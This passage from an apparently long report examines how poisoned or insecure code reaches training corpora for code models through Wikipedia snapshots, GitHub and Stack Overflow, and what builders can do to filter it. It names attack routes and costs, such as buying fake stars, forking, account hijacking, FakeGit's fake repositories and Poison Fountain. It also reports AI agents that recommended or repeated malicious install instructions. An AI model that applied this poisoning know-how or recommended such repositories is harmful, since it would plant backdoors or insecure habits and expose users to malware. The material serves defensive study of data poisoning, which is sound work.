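Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* describes how developers added SHA-256 checksums to the new exports, which help detect changes made to a file after Wikimedia creates it. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the checksum. A builder who downloads Wikipedia from one of the many mirror sites can compute the file's checksum and compare it with the one Wikimedia published. This check doesn't detect a frontrunning edit, because the edit is already in the file when Wikimedia computes the checksum.

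Carlini and colleagues recommended checksums for another kind of dataset, one that lists web addresses instead of containing the material itself. Whoever controls an address can replace its contents after the list is published, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. They found that someone could have taken control of 0.01% of the images in a dataset of 400 million by spending $60 on expired domain names. A Wikipedia snapshot does not have this weakness, because everyone who downloads it gets the same text.

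The 2022 measurement is now difficult to apply. The 6.5% depended partly on how the old system worked through the articles. The new exports draw on a table of page content that Wikimedia already keeps for other purposes, so the point at which an edit is too late to get in may be different. Revert times depend on people and bots, so the new system would not change them directly. Only a new measurement would show whether frontrunning is now easier or harder, and no published study appears to have made one. Graf and colleagues cited the 2022 measurement for Wikipedia and took their own on comment sections elsewhere on the web. The estimate is probably more relevant to `pages-articles`, which still comes from the old system, and to the older snapshots that many corpora contain.

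### Checking a snapshot against later edits

Corpus builders can apply a hold-back period themselves, without waiting for Wikimedia to introduce one, because Wikipedia's editing history is public. Wikimedia Foundation's *Analytics Datasets* describes a monthly dataset that covers all edits since 2001 and marks both reverts and the edits they undid. A builder could take the 1 March snapshot, wait for the data released in early April, and check whether anyone reverted the snapshot's version of each article during March. If so, the builder would replace that version with the restored text or leave the article out.

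An old snapshot requires no wait. A developer who still uses Wikipedia text from March 2023 could check it today against more than three years of later edits. This would remove far more bad edits than a one-day wait would, including those on pages that nobody looked at for months.

The builder could also use the full history to choose, for each article, the most recent version that remained in place for, say, a week, even if it was not the version on the page when Wikimedia made the snapshot. This would exclude any edit that editors reverted within an hour. It needs more computing, since the history of English Wikipedia runs to terabytes, and it is less reliable on pages that nobody visits, where a version can last a week without anyone having read it. A builder who trained on the whole history, instead of choosing one version per article, would include all the vandalism that editors had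 removed.

These checks only work if the builder knows which version of each article is in the corpus. Many ready-made copies of Wikipedia are plain text, and Wikimedia Enterprise points out that the conversion discards details such as who made the latest revision and when. Its free dataset on Hugging Face keeps this information. With a plain-text copy, the builder has to identify the version by comparing the text with the article's edit history, which is slow. Storing the revision number with each article from the start is much easier.

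A builder who automates the check also has to decide which reverts to trust, because Wikimedia's dataset marks an edit as reverted whether the revert corrected an error or removed something true. The builder could accept only reverts by experienced editors, or only those that other editors left in place for some time. For a corpus with millions of articles, the simplest option may be to drop every article whose copied version someone later reverted. There should only be a few thousand of them, and losing a few correct ones does little harm.

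### Text that nobody removes

The revert times from 2021 and 2022 come mostly from edits that volunteers or bots spotted quickly. Text that survives the first few days often stays. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset on the history of French Wikipedia, covers 154 million revisions up to April 2026, of which editors reverted 5.3%. Excluding reverts and the edits they removed, 60.6% of the sentences people added over 25 years were still there at the end. Some of those sentences were recent, and most were presumably accurate. But the figure suggests that editors don't routinely rewrite old text, so a false sentence that gets past the first check may well remain.

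Citations of retracted papers offer a better test, because there is a definite fact to correct. A journal retracts a paper to warn readers not to rely on its findings, so a Wikipedia article that cites the paper as good evidence needs changing. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) found that the median time before editors corrected a problematic citation was 1,344 days, or more than three and a half years. The median ranged from about 228 days in the physical sciences to 2,720 days in the life sciences. The estimate accounts for citations that nobody had yet corrected.

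None of this was poisoning, and a retracted paper is an unusually hard error to notice, because the sentence citing it may have been reasonable when someone wrote it. But a carefully planted falsehood would be hard to notice too. When a correction takes years, a hold-back period of a day or even a month makes little difference. For claims that a model must get right, such as which encryption modes are safe, a builder would do better to check the relevant articles against an independent source than to wait for Wikipedia's editors.

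Machine-written text adds to what volunteers have to check. *HelloFresh* counted 300,000 reverts in a month, and language models can produce new articles much faster than people can read them. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites estimates that AI-generated text makes up a measurable and growing share of new Wikipedia articles, though these estimates depend on detection software, which makes mistakes. English Wikipedia now permits such text only under narrow conditions. It also has an organised clean-up project and a rule that lets administrators quickly delete unreviewed pages written by a language model. German Wikipedia has considered a complete ban, while other editions have developed their policies unevenly.

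Some of the smaller editions consisted largely of software-generated text long before chatbots. According to *Machines in the Margins* (2025), software generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions, and a single user generated over a million articles of disputed quality in the Egyptian Arabic edition. Most of these articles probably have few human readers, so an error in the program or its source data could appear on thousands of pages without anyone objecting. A developer who adds every language to a corpus takes in all of this text, most of which is of little use for training a code model.

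Deleted articles also need a separate check. Administrators can delete an article without reverting an edit, so a builder who looks only for reverts could keep an article that Wikipedia has removed. Comparing the snapshot's list of articles with a later list would find most of these, but it would also flag articles that editors had only renamed or merged.

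## Taking in GitHub: publication without review and unreliable signs of trust

On Wikipedia, a claim that ECB is a good way to encrypt files has to get past other editors or reach the snapshot before they correct it. On GitHub, anyone can open a free account and, within minutes, publish a file-encryption tool that uses ECB. Nobody reviews the repository before it becomes public. A stranger who later notices the weak encryption can open an issue, propose a correction, or copy the project and fix the copy, but only the owner and people the owner has invited can change the original.

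GitHub takes down repositories and accounts that break its rules, including those against malware and faked popularity. But publishing bad code is not against the rules, so a corpus builder has no equivalent of Wikipedia's revert history. An attacker also doesn't have to guess a snapshot date, because the repository can stay online until someone collects it.

### Five ways in

The simplest way to get poisoned code into training data through GitHub is to create a new repository. The attacker writes every file, and only a visitor who reads the code could notice a problem. A project without users has no such visitors, but software that collects training data will copy it just as it would a famous project unless a rule excludes it.

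A fork is a copy of a repository under another account that GitHub marks as a fork. Its owner can change a few lines among thousands of good ones and keep the original's documentation, history and licence. The original's maintainers could find the change by comparing the two versions, but they have little reason to look, and a popular project can have thousands of forks. Builders can leave out all marked forks. That doesn't exclude copies that someone uploaded as new repositories, although deduplication removes many of those.

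Getting a change into a trusted project is much harder, because a maintainer normally reads it first. Other contributors can also see it, and users may notice its effects. If the change does get in, it becomes part of a project that passes any test of popularity. In the xz case of 2024, a contributor spent about two years winning the trust of a compression library's maintainer, then added a backdoor into computers that used the library. An engineer discovered it while investigating slow logins. A weakness such as ECB in a rarely used option would not slow anything down, so it might last longer.

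Issues and comments need no approval on most public projects. Maintainers are the most likely to notice a bad one, since GitHub notifies them, and they can delete it, but on an abandoned project there may be nobody reading. *Weaponizing the Commons* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) lists issue spam among eight kinds of abuse on GitHub and describes attackers who post phishing messages automatically.

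Finally, an attacker can hijack an account and publish with its owner's authority. The change looks like normal work until the owner or another maintainer notices it. Attackers can also target a project's automated build system. The blogger Stéphane Robert describes a February 2026 campaign in which a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw, presenting itself as an autonomous security research agent, targeted seven major repositories. The security company StepSecurity confirmed that the attacker's code ran in at least four of them. Such attacks take more skill than publishing a repository, and more access than an outsider with an ordinary account has, but a successful attacker could put poisoned samples in places that a corpus builder would have good reason to trust.

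### What each copy keeps

Once a bad file is public, its chance of reaching a corpus depends partly on how the builder collects code. The builder can clone a repository directly with Git, the version-control software that GitHub is built on, which copies the repository's files and history. Software Heritage copies the same material into its archive and returns to many repositories later. GH Archive contains only a record of GitHub events, without the files.

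| Route | After GitHub or the owner deletes the repository | After the owner corrects a file |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cloning | Existing clones remain, but nobody can make new ones | An existing clone keeps the bad version until the builder updates it |
| Software Heritage | The archive normally keeps its copy | The archive can hold both versions, so the result depends on which one the builder takes |
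| GH Archive | Records of events remain, including the text of issues and comments | Files aren't in the archive, and the original text of an edited comment remains |

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, encountered these differences while studying repositories that appeared to have bought popularity. GH Archive recorded who had starred each repository and when. But about 90% of the repositories were no longer available on GitHub, so the researchers had only the names of those. They cloned the remaining 1,783 as soon as they identified them. World of Code, another archive of public code, had kept only a small portion of the deleted ones.

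Deleting a malicious project from GitHub protects builders who clone later, but may not protect those who rely on an archive. If Software Heritage copied the project in March and GitHub removed it in April, a corpus built from the archive in May could still contain it. The archive will often miss short-lived projects, though, and 84% of the repositories that He and colleagues studied had less than ten days of recorded activity.

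A builder who uses an archive can check which of its repositories still exist on GitHub. In a study by He and colleagues, 90.4% of the repositories with suspected campaigns of fake stars had disappeared, compared with 5.0% of a random sample of repositories with at least 50 stars. At those rates, if 1,000 of the 100,000 repositories in a collection had such campaigns, dropping every repository that has since disappeared would remove about 900 of those 1,000, along with about 5,000 of the other 99,000. That loss is reasonable for a large corpus. A builder using the 2023 copy behind The Stack v2 could draw on three years of deletions.

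This works best against the abuse that GitHub already looks for. Most of the deleted repositories had names suggesting pirated software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats, and He and colleagues infer that they were probably spreading malware. A tidy encryption tool that uses ECB doesn't harm people who just visit its page, so it would probably remain online, as would thousands of similar tools by programmers who didn't know that ECB is insecure.

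A repository can also change after someone has approved it. He and colleagues found one that looked like an ordinary machine-learning project for six months before its owner added a link to malware. A builder who reviewed it in the first month and collected it in the seventh would have trained on a version they had not reviewed. Git gives every version its own identifier, computed from the contents and history, so a builder can record the identifier of the version they reviewed and collect only that version.

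### Stars, forks and other signs of trust

Nobody can read millions of repositories before collecting them, so model builders look for quick signs of quality. The best known is the star, which users give a repository with one click to bookmark it or show appreciation. *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (Li, Li et al., 2022) describes developers who crawl popular repositories, for example those with more than 600 stars. It also points out that an attacker can use many fake accounts to make a poisoned repository look popular.

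In July 2024, He and colleagues found sellers on the open web offering GitHub stars for as little as $0.10 each, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100. At that price, 600 stars would cost $60. A 600-star threshold applies to the whole repository, which might contain hundreds of poisoned files, so an attacker who needed 250 samples could in principle buy stars for only one repository. Builders can make this more expensive by limiting how much they take from each repository.

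To measure the trade, He and colleagues searched GH Archive's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for two patterns. In the first, an account stars one repository and then does almost nothing else. In the second, which they call lockstep, a group of at least 50 accounts repeatedly stars the same repositories at about the same time. There must be at least ten such repositories, each starred by at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. A seller who promises quick delivery and reuses accounts will tend to produce this pattern.

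The search found about 6 million suspected fake stars. Fake accounts also star popular repositories to look normal, so some of these stars were on well-known projects that had probably not bought any. He et al. therefore kept only repositories where suspected fakes made up more than half the stars in at least one busy month and more than a tenth of the total. That left 18,617 repositories, 301,000 accounts and 3.81 million stars, or about 205 stars per repository.

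Fake stars never exceeded about 1% of all stars in a month, but at the peak in July 2024, 16.7% of the repositories that received at least 50 stars that month had suspected fake-star campaigns. The share of stars is so much smaller because famous projects collect enormous numbers of genuine stars, while a campaign often consists of a few hundred bought ones. The share of repositories is more relevant to a dataset builder who sets a low minimum star count. A high minimum would exclude most of the campaigns in the study, but only because their buyers had no reason to pay for more stars. It would also exclude many small, well-written projects.

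These are suspected fakes, since nobody outside GitHub can see evidence such as the accounts' internet addresses. He and colleagues partially tested their method on a malware campaign that Check Point Research had described in 2024, in which fake accounts starred, forked and watched malicious repositories. The method detected 81% of the campaign's repositories and 76% of its accounts. This test measures how much the method misses in one kind of campaign, but not how often it wrongly flags honest projects. The high deletion rate suggests that most of the flags were correct.

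Forks have the same weakness. About 7.5% of the accounts in the campaigns mostly starred and forked repositories, and He and colleagues suspect that the operators of these accounts sell both stars and forks.

Account age is harder to fake quickly, but it doesn't reliably separate fake accounts from real ones. About a third of the accounts in the campaigns were active for just one day, but the lockstep accounts had lifespans much like those of ordinary users, and some published code, perhaps to look more real. Stars from new accounts aren't strong evidence of fraud either. *Adoption and Ecosystem Health* (2026), a study of frameworks for building AI agents, flags stars from accounts up to seven days old, from accounts with empty profiles, and from bursts of 50 or more in an hour. The framework Langflow once received 117 stars in an hour, and most of the stars flagged for it came from accounts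 opened that same day. The study does not conclude that anyone bought them, because a project that suddenly becomes popular can attract many new users at once.

Cheng and colleagues describe several other ways to fake a reputation. Anyone can name a famous developer as co-author of a change by entering that person's email address, and GitHub doesn't tell the developer. Some users pad their public record with trivial comments on closed issues. Some owners automate constant updates to a repository so that it looks well maintained. These tricks can fool a builder who prefers known contributors or recent activity, much as fake stars can fool one who counts stars.

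Their software for detecting all eight kinds of abuse scored above 89% on every measure, but it was tested on only 392 examples, about half of them abusive, and real abuse is much rarer. Such scores imply that the software would catch roughly 90% of abusive repositories and wrongly flag roughly 10% of the rest. If 1% of the repositories in a collection were abusive, it would therefore flag about eleven legitimate repositories for each abusive one. That might be acceptable to someone building a training set who has more code than they need, but it would not justify accusing anyone of abuse.

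A licence file is even weaker evidence, because anyone can paste one into a repository, and someone who copies an open-source project normally copies its licence too. A poisoned repository aimed at a corpus that requires a permissive licence will therefore probably have one that looks valid. An attacker targeting StarCoder2 would not have needed a licence, because BigCode also accepted files without one.

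Use by other programmers seems harder to buy. Only 229 of the 18,617 repositories had packages in the public registries from which programmers install libraries. Of their 738 packages, more than 70% had no other package that depended on them. GitHub's list of trending projects was also fairly resistant to manipulation. Only 78 of the repositories appeared on it, according to a record that covers five programming languages. He and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stars from people who use the software. A corpus built only from widely used packages would be smaller and would leave out most applications, including many of the whole programs that make GitHub valuable. Wide use also doesn't mean that code is secure, since plenty of popular software has used ECB.

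### FakeGit: thousands of repositories in one campaign

In July 2026, the browser company Island published *AgentBaiting*, an investigation of a malware operation called FakeGit. Island counted about 7,600 malicious repositories from about 6,600 accounts. Some 1,400 were about AI tools, agents or workflows, and over 800 of these posed as add-ons that let an agent use another service, such as Gmail or a company database. The AI-related part peaked in April, when the operators created nearly 300 repositories.

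The operators copied or invented projects and published them under convincing names. One account closely imitated an established developer's profile, with a name that differed by a single character. One repository borrowed the name and description of a collection with more than 67,000 stars. Its own 63 stars and 18 forks were enough to make it look established at a glance. In each repository, the operators instructed readers to download and run a ZIP file containing SmartLoader, a program that installed software to steal passwords and active login sessions.

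FakeGit's operators spread malware, and Island presents no evidence that they also wanted to influence training data. Their repositories would have been a clumsy way to do it. Code corpora normally leave out ZIP files, so someone building one would have collected mostly instructions, invented documentation and copied source code. A model trained on this might learn to tell users to download a file and ignore the security warning, though there is no sign that any model did.

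The campaign is mainly evidence about how much effort data poisoning takes. Its operators did not have to break into GitHub or any of the projects they imitated. If an attacker published 7,600 repositories with one poisoned file in each, each file would need only about a one-in-thirty chance of inclusion for a corpus to end up with 250 poisoned samples, the number Souly and colleagues give. FakeGit also averaged just over one repository per account, so limiting how much a corpus builder takes from each account would have excluded very little of it.

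Writing the text for a fake repository is no longer a serious obstacle. Trend Micro's 2025 report on an earlier SmartLoader campaign, *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution*, describes fake repositories that AI-generated content made more convincing. Code that appears to work but contains a subtle fault takes more care to write than an advertisement for a game cheat, though a language model could help with that too.

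Island sells security products, so it has an interest in making the threat look large. Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories* repeats Island's figures without checking them, but adds that another company, Straiker AI, had reported part of the activity earlier in the year. Island also published lists of the repositories and file checksums, which others can examine. Island's most dramatic figure is more than 14 million downloads from about 200 repositories, which is not a count of infected computers.

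Island also found over 600 listings for the fake projects in public directories of AI tools, some of which reproduced the repositories' instructions in full. These pages remain online when a repository is deleted, and a developer who takes text from a general web crawl could still collect them. AI agents also found the repositories while carrying out tasks, rather than through training. In Island's tests, Gemini and ChatGPT recommended one repository, while Claude Code repeated the installation instructions of another in one run and rejected it in others.

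### Activists who want to damage AI models

FakeGit's operators wanted to steal passwords, but another group openly says it wants to spoil training data. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that supplies faulty text for website owners to serve to AI companies' crawlers. The organisers call machine intelligence a threat to the human species and write on their website, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." They promise a practically endless supply of the text. A source told the news site The Register that the text is code with logic errors and other bugs.

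Poison Fountain spreads through websites whose owners add hidden links to their pages. A crawler that follows one of these links receives the bad code. A builder who copies code only from GitHub would miss it unless someone posted it there too, but one who also extracts code from a web crawl could collect it.

Poison Fountain exists, and other people have built software around it. *Discourse Poison Fountain* is a plug-in for online forums that adds hidden links for visitors who have not logged in. Another program, *miasma 0.2.4*, traps crawlers in a series of linked pages filled with Poison Fountain's text. It resembles Nepenthes, which 404 Media covered in January 2025. Nepenthes sends crawlers around an endless maze of links to waste their time and computing power.

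The larger claims of Poison Fountain's organisers are much less certain. The report that they work for major US AI companies rests on one unnamed source in The Register. Futurism leaves open how many sites will take part and whether AI companies can easily filter out the material. No published test appears to show that Poison Fountain has made any model worse.

There are good reasons to doubt that poisoned code will damage models' general ability to program. Such damage would probably require poisoning a large share of the corpus, and developers' ordinary tests would reveal it. Public code is already full of bugs, yet models learn to program from it. In the Hacker News discussion *Poison Fountain*, which atomic128 started, one commenter rejects the related idea that models must decline as they train on AI-generated text. The commenter argues that researchers can react to what they see and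 that newer models had become better at writing code.

The poison is also easy to avoid when the forum plug-in uses its default setting, which lists the bad pages in robots.txt, the file where website owners list pages that crawlers should not visit. A crawler that obeys the file never collects them. This default fits the activists' complaint about companies that ignore website owners' wishes, and it gives corpus builders a practical reason to respect those wishes.

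Website owners who install miasma also take a risk, because they are agreeing to publish whatever Poison Fountain's organisers supply, which could change from buggy code to something worse. Miasma's developers warn that they don't control what Poison Fountain sends and can't guarantee that it is safe.

Others object that poisoning could harm systems it isn't aimed at. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, an August 2026 article about the wider movement, argues that large companies clean their data heavily, while systems for hospitals, banks and government agencies often have narrower datasets and fewer checks. The article gives no example of such harm, and a hospital's model may never be trained on text from a public forum. But the concern is reasonable for code models, because a small research group that trains on a web crawl with simple filters would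 be more exposed to Poison Fountain than the companies its organisers want to stop.

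## Taking in Stack Overflow: answers, edits, votes and insecure examples

Stack Overflow users can vote on one another's answers, edit them and sometimes delete them, whereas the owner of a GitHub repository decides what goes into it. Corpus builders therefore get a public record of how other programmers reacted to each piece of code on Stack Overflow. That record mostly shows whether the code solved someone's problem, which insecure code can also do.

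### How an answer appears, changes and disappears

Suppose someone asks how to encrypt a file in Java, and a stranger replies with ten lines of code that use ECB. The reply goes online without anyone's approval. The asker runs the code, sees the file encrypt and decrypt correctly, and marks the answer as accepted. Other readers can intervene, but their options depend on their reputation, a score that rises mainly when other users vote for their posts. Stack Overflow's *A Theory of Moderation* (2009) describes reputation as a very rough measure of the community's trust and lists the main thresholds.

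| Reputation | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| 15 | Flag a post for moderators |
| 500 | Review posts from new users |
| 2,000 | Edit anyone's question or answer without approval |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen a question |
| 10,000 | See deleted posts and vote to delete questions |
| 15,000 | Protect a question, so that only users with more than 10 points can answer |
| 20,000 | Vote to delete answers with negative scores |

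Authors can change their own answers at any time. Anyone else with fewer than 2,000 points can only suggest a change, which waits in a queue for users with editing rights, according to Physics Stack Exchange. Stack Exchange's rule is that two votes to approve or two to reject decide the outcome. A user without editing rights who wants to add ECB to someone else's good answer therefore needs two reviewers to approve the change, whereas most Wikipedia edits go live at once. Any edit to an answer also moves its question to the top of the home page, where regular users may notice it.

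An answer keeps its votes when its text changes. If the author rewrites an answer with 200 votes, the new version still has 200 votes, although nobody voted for it. A builder who relies on scores should check how much a popular answer changed in its latest edit.

Users seldom have grounds to delete an answer because its code is insecure. Even those with 20,000 points can vote to delete only answers that score −1 or lower. According to Stack Exchange's *trusted user* help page, such votes are for answers that are extremely poor or don't address the question. The ECB answer does address the question, and its score is probably positive. A moderator can delete any post with a single vote, but moderators mostly deal with posts that users have flagged. More likely, someone edits the code or leaves a warning in a comment, or nobody does anything.

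The meaning of a vote has also changed recently. Users needed 15 points to vote for a post and 125 to vote against one until Stack Overflow (2025) opened voting to everyone. A score from 2026 may therefore include votes from people who have never written an answer. In describing the experiment behind this change, Stack Overflow said it would reverse votes from newcomers whose voting patterns looked suspicious. Stack Overflow (2026) has since let all users ask open-ended questions, and acceptance presumably means less when a question has no single right answer.

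### What the data release keeps

Stack Exchange releases a copy of each site's content every three months. Before downloading it, users must tick a box saying they don't intend to train a large language model on it. According to the wording quoted in heise online's *Stack Exchange restricts data access for generative AI*, Stack Overflow may refuse future downloads to anyone who distributes the file for such training. Volunteers still upload copies to public sites. One copy, *Stack Exchange data dump*, covers posts up to 31 March 2026.

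The release keeps most of the signals that readers see on the site. Each post includes its score, dates and the account numbers of its author and last editor, and questions also have tags and view counts. The release has included the full edit history since November 2010, according to Stack Overflow's *Creative Commons Data Dump Jan 11* (2011). A user's bug report, *Latest data dump has invalid XML and invalid characters*, quotes a record from that history, which shows that it was still included after the company changed its terms in 2024.

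A builder can therefore see when the current version of an answer appeared and go back to an earlier one. Following a single snippet of code is harder because, as Jallow and Bugiel (2025) point out in *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, the release records versions of whole posts, not of the snippets inside them. A research dataset called SOTorrent matched the snippets across versions, but its maintainers stopped updating it in December 2020. Jallow and Bugiel used SOTorrent's open-source software to build a newer edition from the June 2022 release.

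Deleted posts are missing from the release, so a builder can compare an old copy with a later one to find answers that have since disappeared. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) describes such a comparison for 3.55 million answers on a group of Stack Exchange sites, of which only 4,663 (0.13%) disappeared between September 2023 and April 2024. Kandpal and colleagues found that newer copies also lack questions that are still online, which makes this check less reliable for those copies.

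The company seems to have planted false posts in the data dump. In August 2025, a user reported in *Fabricated data in posts.xml for multiple/all data dumps* that the files for three sites each contained one invented question and one invented answer. The posts were not on the live sites, and one pair discussed a nonexistent version of Microsoft's SQL Server. Other users found similar pairs in two more files. Stack Exchange Community's *Stack Exchange Data Dump 2025-12-31* (2025) says that these entries began with the release of 30 June 2025 and calls them "watermarking/data poisoning", but says nobody had found any in the December release.

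Watermarking is the more plausible purpose, because two odd posts per site could help the company recognise its data later but would hardly damage a model. The user who reported the posts found no official explanation. The episode gives corpus builders a reason to check that posts in a release also exist on the site, even when the file comes directly from the publisher.

Model developers can pay for access instead. Stack Overflow advertises more than 58 million questions and answers, feedback from users and moderators, and continuous access to new posts. Continuous access has the same drawback as Wikipedia's live feed, because a new answer can reach the developer before anyone votes on it or corrects it. A buyer should ask whether the feed also delivers later edits and deletions.

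### Why a high score doesn't mean secure code

People vote for answers that help them, and they can usually tell at once whether code runs. The ECB answer runs, but it isn't secure. *Measuring the Effects of Stack Overflow Code Snippet Evolution*, by Jallow, Schilling and colleagues, summarises a laboratory study with 54 developers. Those who consulted Stack Overflow were more likely to write code that worked, but less likely to write secure code, than those who used books or official documentation.

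Scores also contain little information for most answers. Jallow and colleagues started with 7.1 million snippets in four programming languages, and the average score was 1.9, which the asker and one other reader could produce. A builder who required a much higher score would discard most of the site and keep mainly answers to common questions, many of them old.

Age matters because an answer can collect votes for years before anyone discovers a problem. Jallow and colleagues describe an answer from August 2009 whose code for handling XML, a common data format, could expose confidential files. A user edited the code in 2011. Almost ten years later someone pointed out the flaw in a comment, and the answer was fixed in March 2021. A corpus built from any release before then would contain the vulnerable code and the votes it had received.

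Acceptance is no better a guide to whether an answer is secure. Jallow and Bugiel ran DICOS, a tool that infers that a snippet was insecure from the kinds of changes people later made to it. It flagged 7.72% of accepted answers and 6.61% of the others. Both percentages are too high, because when the researchers checked a sample of the flagged posts by hand, only 11% were insecure. With so many false alarms, the small difference between the two groups is meaningless, but these results don't suggest that accepted answers are safer.

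A user's reputation doesn't help much in spotting insecure code either. In the Python answers that Jallow and Bugiel examined, users who had posted insecure code had about the same reputation as users who hadn't. For C and C++, reputation had an extremely small effect. Users can earn a high reputation by answering questions about web design without knowing anything about ciphers.

### Insecure code without an attacker

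Early research on this problem focused on code copied from Stack Overflow into finished software. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer and colleagues searched 1,305,820 Android apps for 1,161 insecure snippets. According to Jallow and colleagues' summary, about 30% of these snippets appeared in security-critical apps. The apps are from an earlier era of Android, so the study is better evidence that programmers copy insecure code than of how often they do it today.

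Jallow and Bugiel repeated six earlier studies on newer data to test whether such findings still held. Four gave significantly different results. The table compares figures from two of them, one on C and C++ and one on Python.

| What the researchers counted | 2018 data | 2022 data |
|---|---|---|
| C and C++ snippets with a security weakness | 11,748 | 30,254 |
| Share of those snippets that nobody had revised | 69% | 80.6% |
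| Python questions with at least one insecure answer | 18.1% | 4.9% |
| Accepted Python answers with insecure code | 9.8% | 2.2% |

Insecure code seems to have become more common in C and C++ answers and less common in Python answers, but both trends need qualifying. The number of weak C and C++ snippets rose by 158%, while the number of snippets long enough to examine rose by only 30%. But Jallow and Bugiel used a newer version of the scanning software, which probably detected problems that the old one had missed. They also report only 5,721 answers whose latest version contained a weakness, which is hard to reconcile with more than 24,000 weak snippets that nobody had ever revised. For Python, the study covered only questions that projects on GitHub cite, and it searched for the names of functions that programmers often misuse. Although the share of questions with insecure answers fell,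 the number of snippets open to code injection more than doubled.

The results changed least for encryption. Fischer and colleagues had published labels for Java and Android snippets from 2016 and 2018, and Jallow and Bugiel checked how those snippets had changed by September 2023. They could trace 2,370 of the 2016 snippets, of which 687 were insecure, and users had fixed only nine of those in seven years. Users had revised 500 posts in the 2018 collection over five years, but 443 of those revisions were cosmetic, such as renaming a variable or tidying the layout, and only eight changed whether the code counted as secure. A recent edit is therefore poor evidence that anyone has looked at the cryptography.

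In the traceable part of the first collection, 29% of answers were insecure, compared with 66% in the second. These figures differ too much for either to be a good estimate for encryption answers in general, let alone for the whole site. But both are far higher than a builder would want, and the insecure answers came from ordinary users trying to help.

Readers notice security problems, but their warnings often stay in the comments. Jallow and Bugiel used a text classifier to find security-related comments on 3.1 million posts. Only about 3% of those posts also had an edit whose description mentioned security. This undercounts the fixes, because most edits have no description, and some of the comments may not have required a fix. Still, a dataset builder who keeps questions and answers but drops comments loses many warnings and keeps the code they refer to.

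Insecure answers also spread to GitHub. Jallow and colleagues compared 1.5 million snippets, with all their past versions, against 11,479 popular GitHub projects. They found 2,405 outdated versions in 2,109 projects. By hand, they confirmed that 26 of these versions, found in 43 projects, lacked a security fix that Stack Overflow already had. Users had forked those 43 projects an average of 1,085 times each. The search covered only popular projects and revised snippets of at least ten lines, so it would have missed most short encryption examples.

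In those 43 projects, it took an average of 1,060 days after a programmer copied the insecure code before someone posted a warning on Stack Overflow, and another 296 days before someone corrected the answer there. The copies on GitHub remained vulnerable. The XML flaw from 2009, for example, was still in Apache Lucene-Solr, a widely used search engine, when the researchers looked. A corpus builder who takes a fully corrected Stack Overflow release can still collect the old mistake from GitHub, possibly many times if deduplication doesn't catch the forks.

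The insecure answers already on Stack Overflow give a model many chances to learn insecure habits without any attack, and they also make an attack harder to detect. The 2018 collection had 6,049 answers about security in Java and Android, of which Fischer and colleagues' classifier judged 3,992 insecure. If someone had planted another 250 insecure answers, the share would have risen from 66.0% to 67.3%. A reviewer who read one of them would see a programmer recommending a bad setting, as thousands of others had done.

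An outsider who only wants a model to suggest ECB more often might change little, because the training data already contains a large number of examples that use it. A backdoor doesn't face this problem, because ordinary answers don't contain its trigger. A high background rate of insecure code is therefore weak evidence of whether a model has a backdoor. A builder who removes insecure examples would improve the model's ordinary behaviour whether or not any of them came from an attacker.

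### The 2024 protest

After Stack Overflow announced an agreement with OpenAI, users complained that nobody had asked for their consent, according to ITPro's *Stack Overflow hailed its OpenAI partnership as a boon for developers*. In May 2024, some contributors tried to delete their answers or replace the text because developers were going to train models on them. TechRadar's *Stack Overflow bans users for altering answers to protest OpenAI deal* identifies one of them as Ben, a designer at Epic Games.

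Moderators restored the altered posts and suspended accounts. Ben said he got a seven-day ban for changing his top-rated answers. The Decoder's *Stack Overflow community and OpenAI clash again over ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the moderators held that posts belong to a collective work and that users can delete them only in exceptional cases. The site's Creative Commons licence partly supports this position.

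Most of this was an attempt to withdraw material from training, which isn't data poisoning in the usual sense. But the protesters could edit popular answers without approval, and the answers kept their votes, so they had the access a poisoner would want. An author who changed CBC to ECB in one old answer would be much harder to notice than one who replaced a whole answer with a complaint about OpenAI.

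Stack Exchange published its last open release in April 2024, a month before the protest, so corpus builders who use that copy have the original answers. Anyone who uses a later release can look for large changes or deletions in May 2024 and find the earlier text in the edit history. Moderators had probably reversed most of the obvious edits and deletions before the next release came out.

### Fewer newcomers and machine-written answers

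Stack Overflow now gets fewer new questions, so its reviewers have less to read, but what they read is more difficult. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) classifies questions by difficulty. Basic ones fell from about a third of the total before generative AI tools appeared to about 6.7% three years later. A reviewer who could spot a mistake in a beginner's loop may be unable to judge an answer about an unusual fault in a distributed database.

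*Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites evidence that the decline is concentrated among newer users, while experienced contributors stay active. This could make new answers more accurate in the short term. In the longer term, the site needs to replace the users who can edit and delete posts, and it takes years to earn the required 20,000 points. Basic questions used to be an easy way for newcomers to start. The site's 24 million existing questions also need maintenance as libraries and security advice change, and hardly anyone fixed the insecure encryption code even when the site was busier.

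Machine-written answers are a separate problem because they are hard to identify. The rules allowed answers to be deleted on suspicion that a language model had written them, but such suspicions are hard to confirm. *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* measures words that language models use unusually often. Among answers posted on code-heavy sites after ChatGPT's release, the deleted ones contained these words at nearly twice the rate of those that stayed. Moderators therefore seem to have removed some machine-written answers, though only 1,867 of the deleted answers dated from after the release.

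Part of the increase in such words came from people who had been answering questions regularly before ChatGPT. Some of them may have used a model to write or polish their answers, and others may simply have picked up its vocabulary. Restricting a corpus to established authors therefore wouldn't reliably keep machine-written text out. Researchers have proposed detectors, including *SOGPTSpotter* (2026), that estimate whether a person or a model wrote an answer, but the builder would still have to check whether the code is safe.

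A builder could avoid nearly all machine-written answers by using only posts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The builder would then miss almost four years of answers about new libraries and newly discovered vulnerabilities, and would still take in the old insecure encryption answers.

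## What planted samples have done to models, and how many it took

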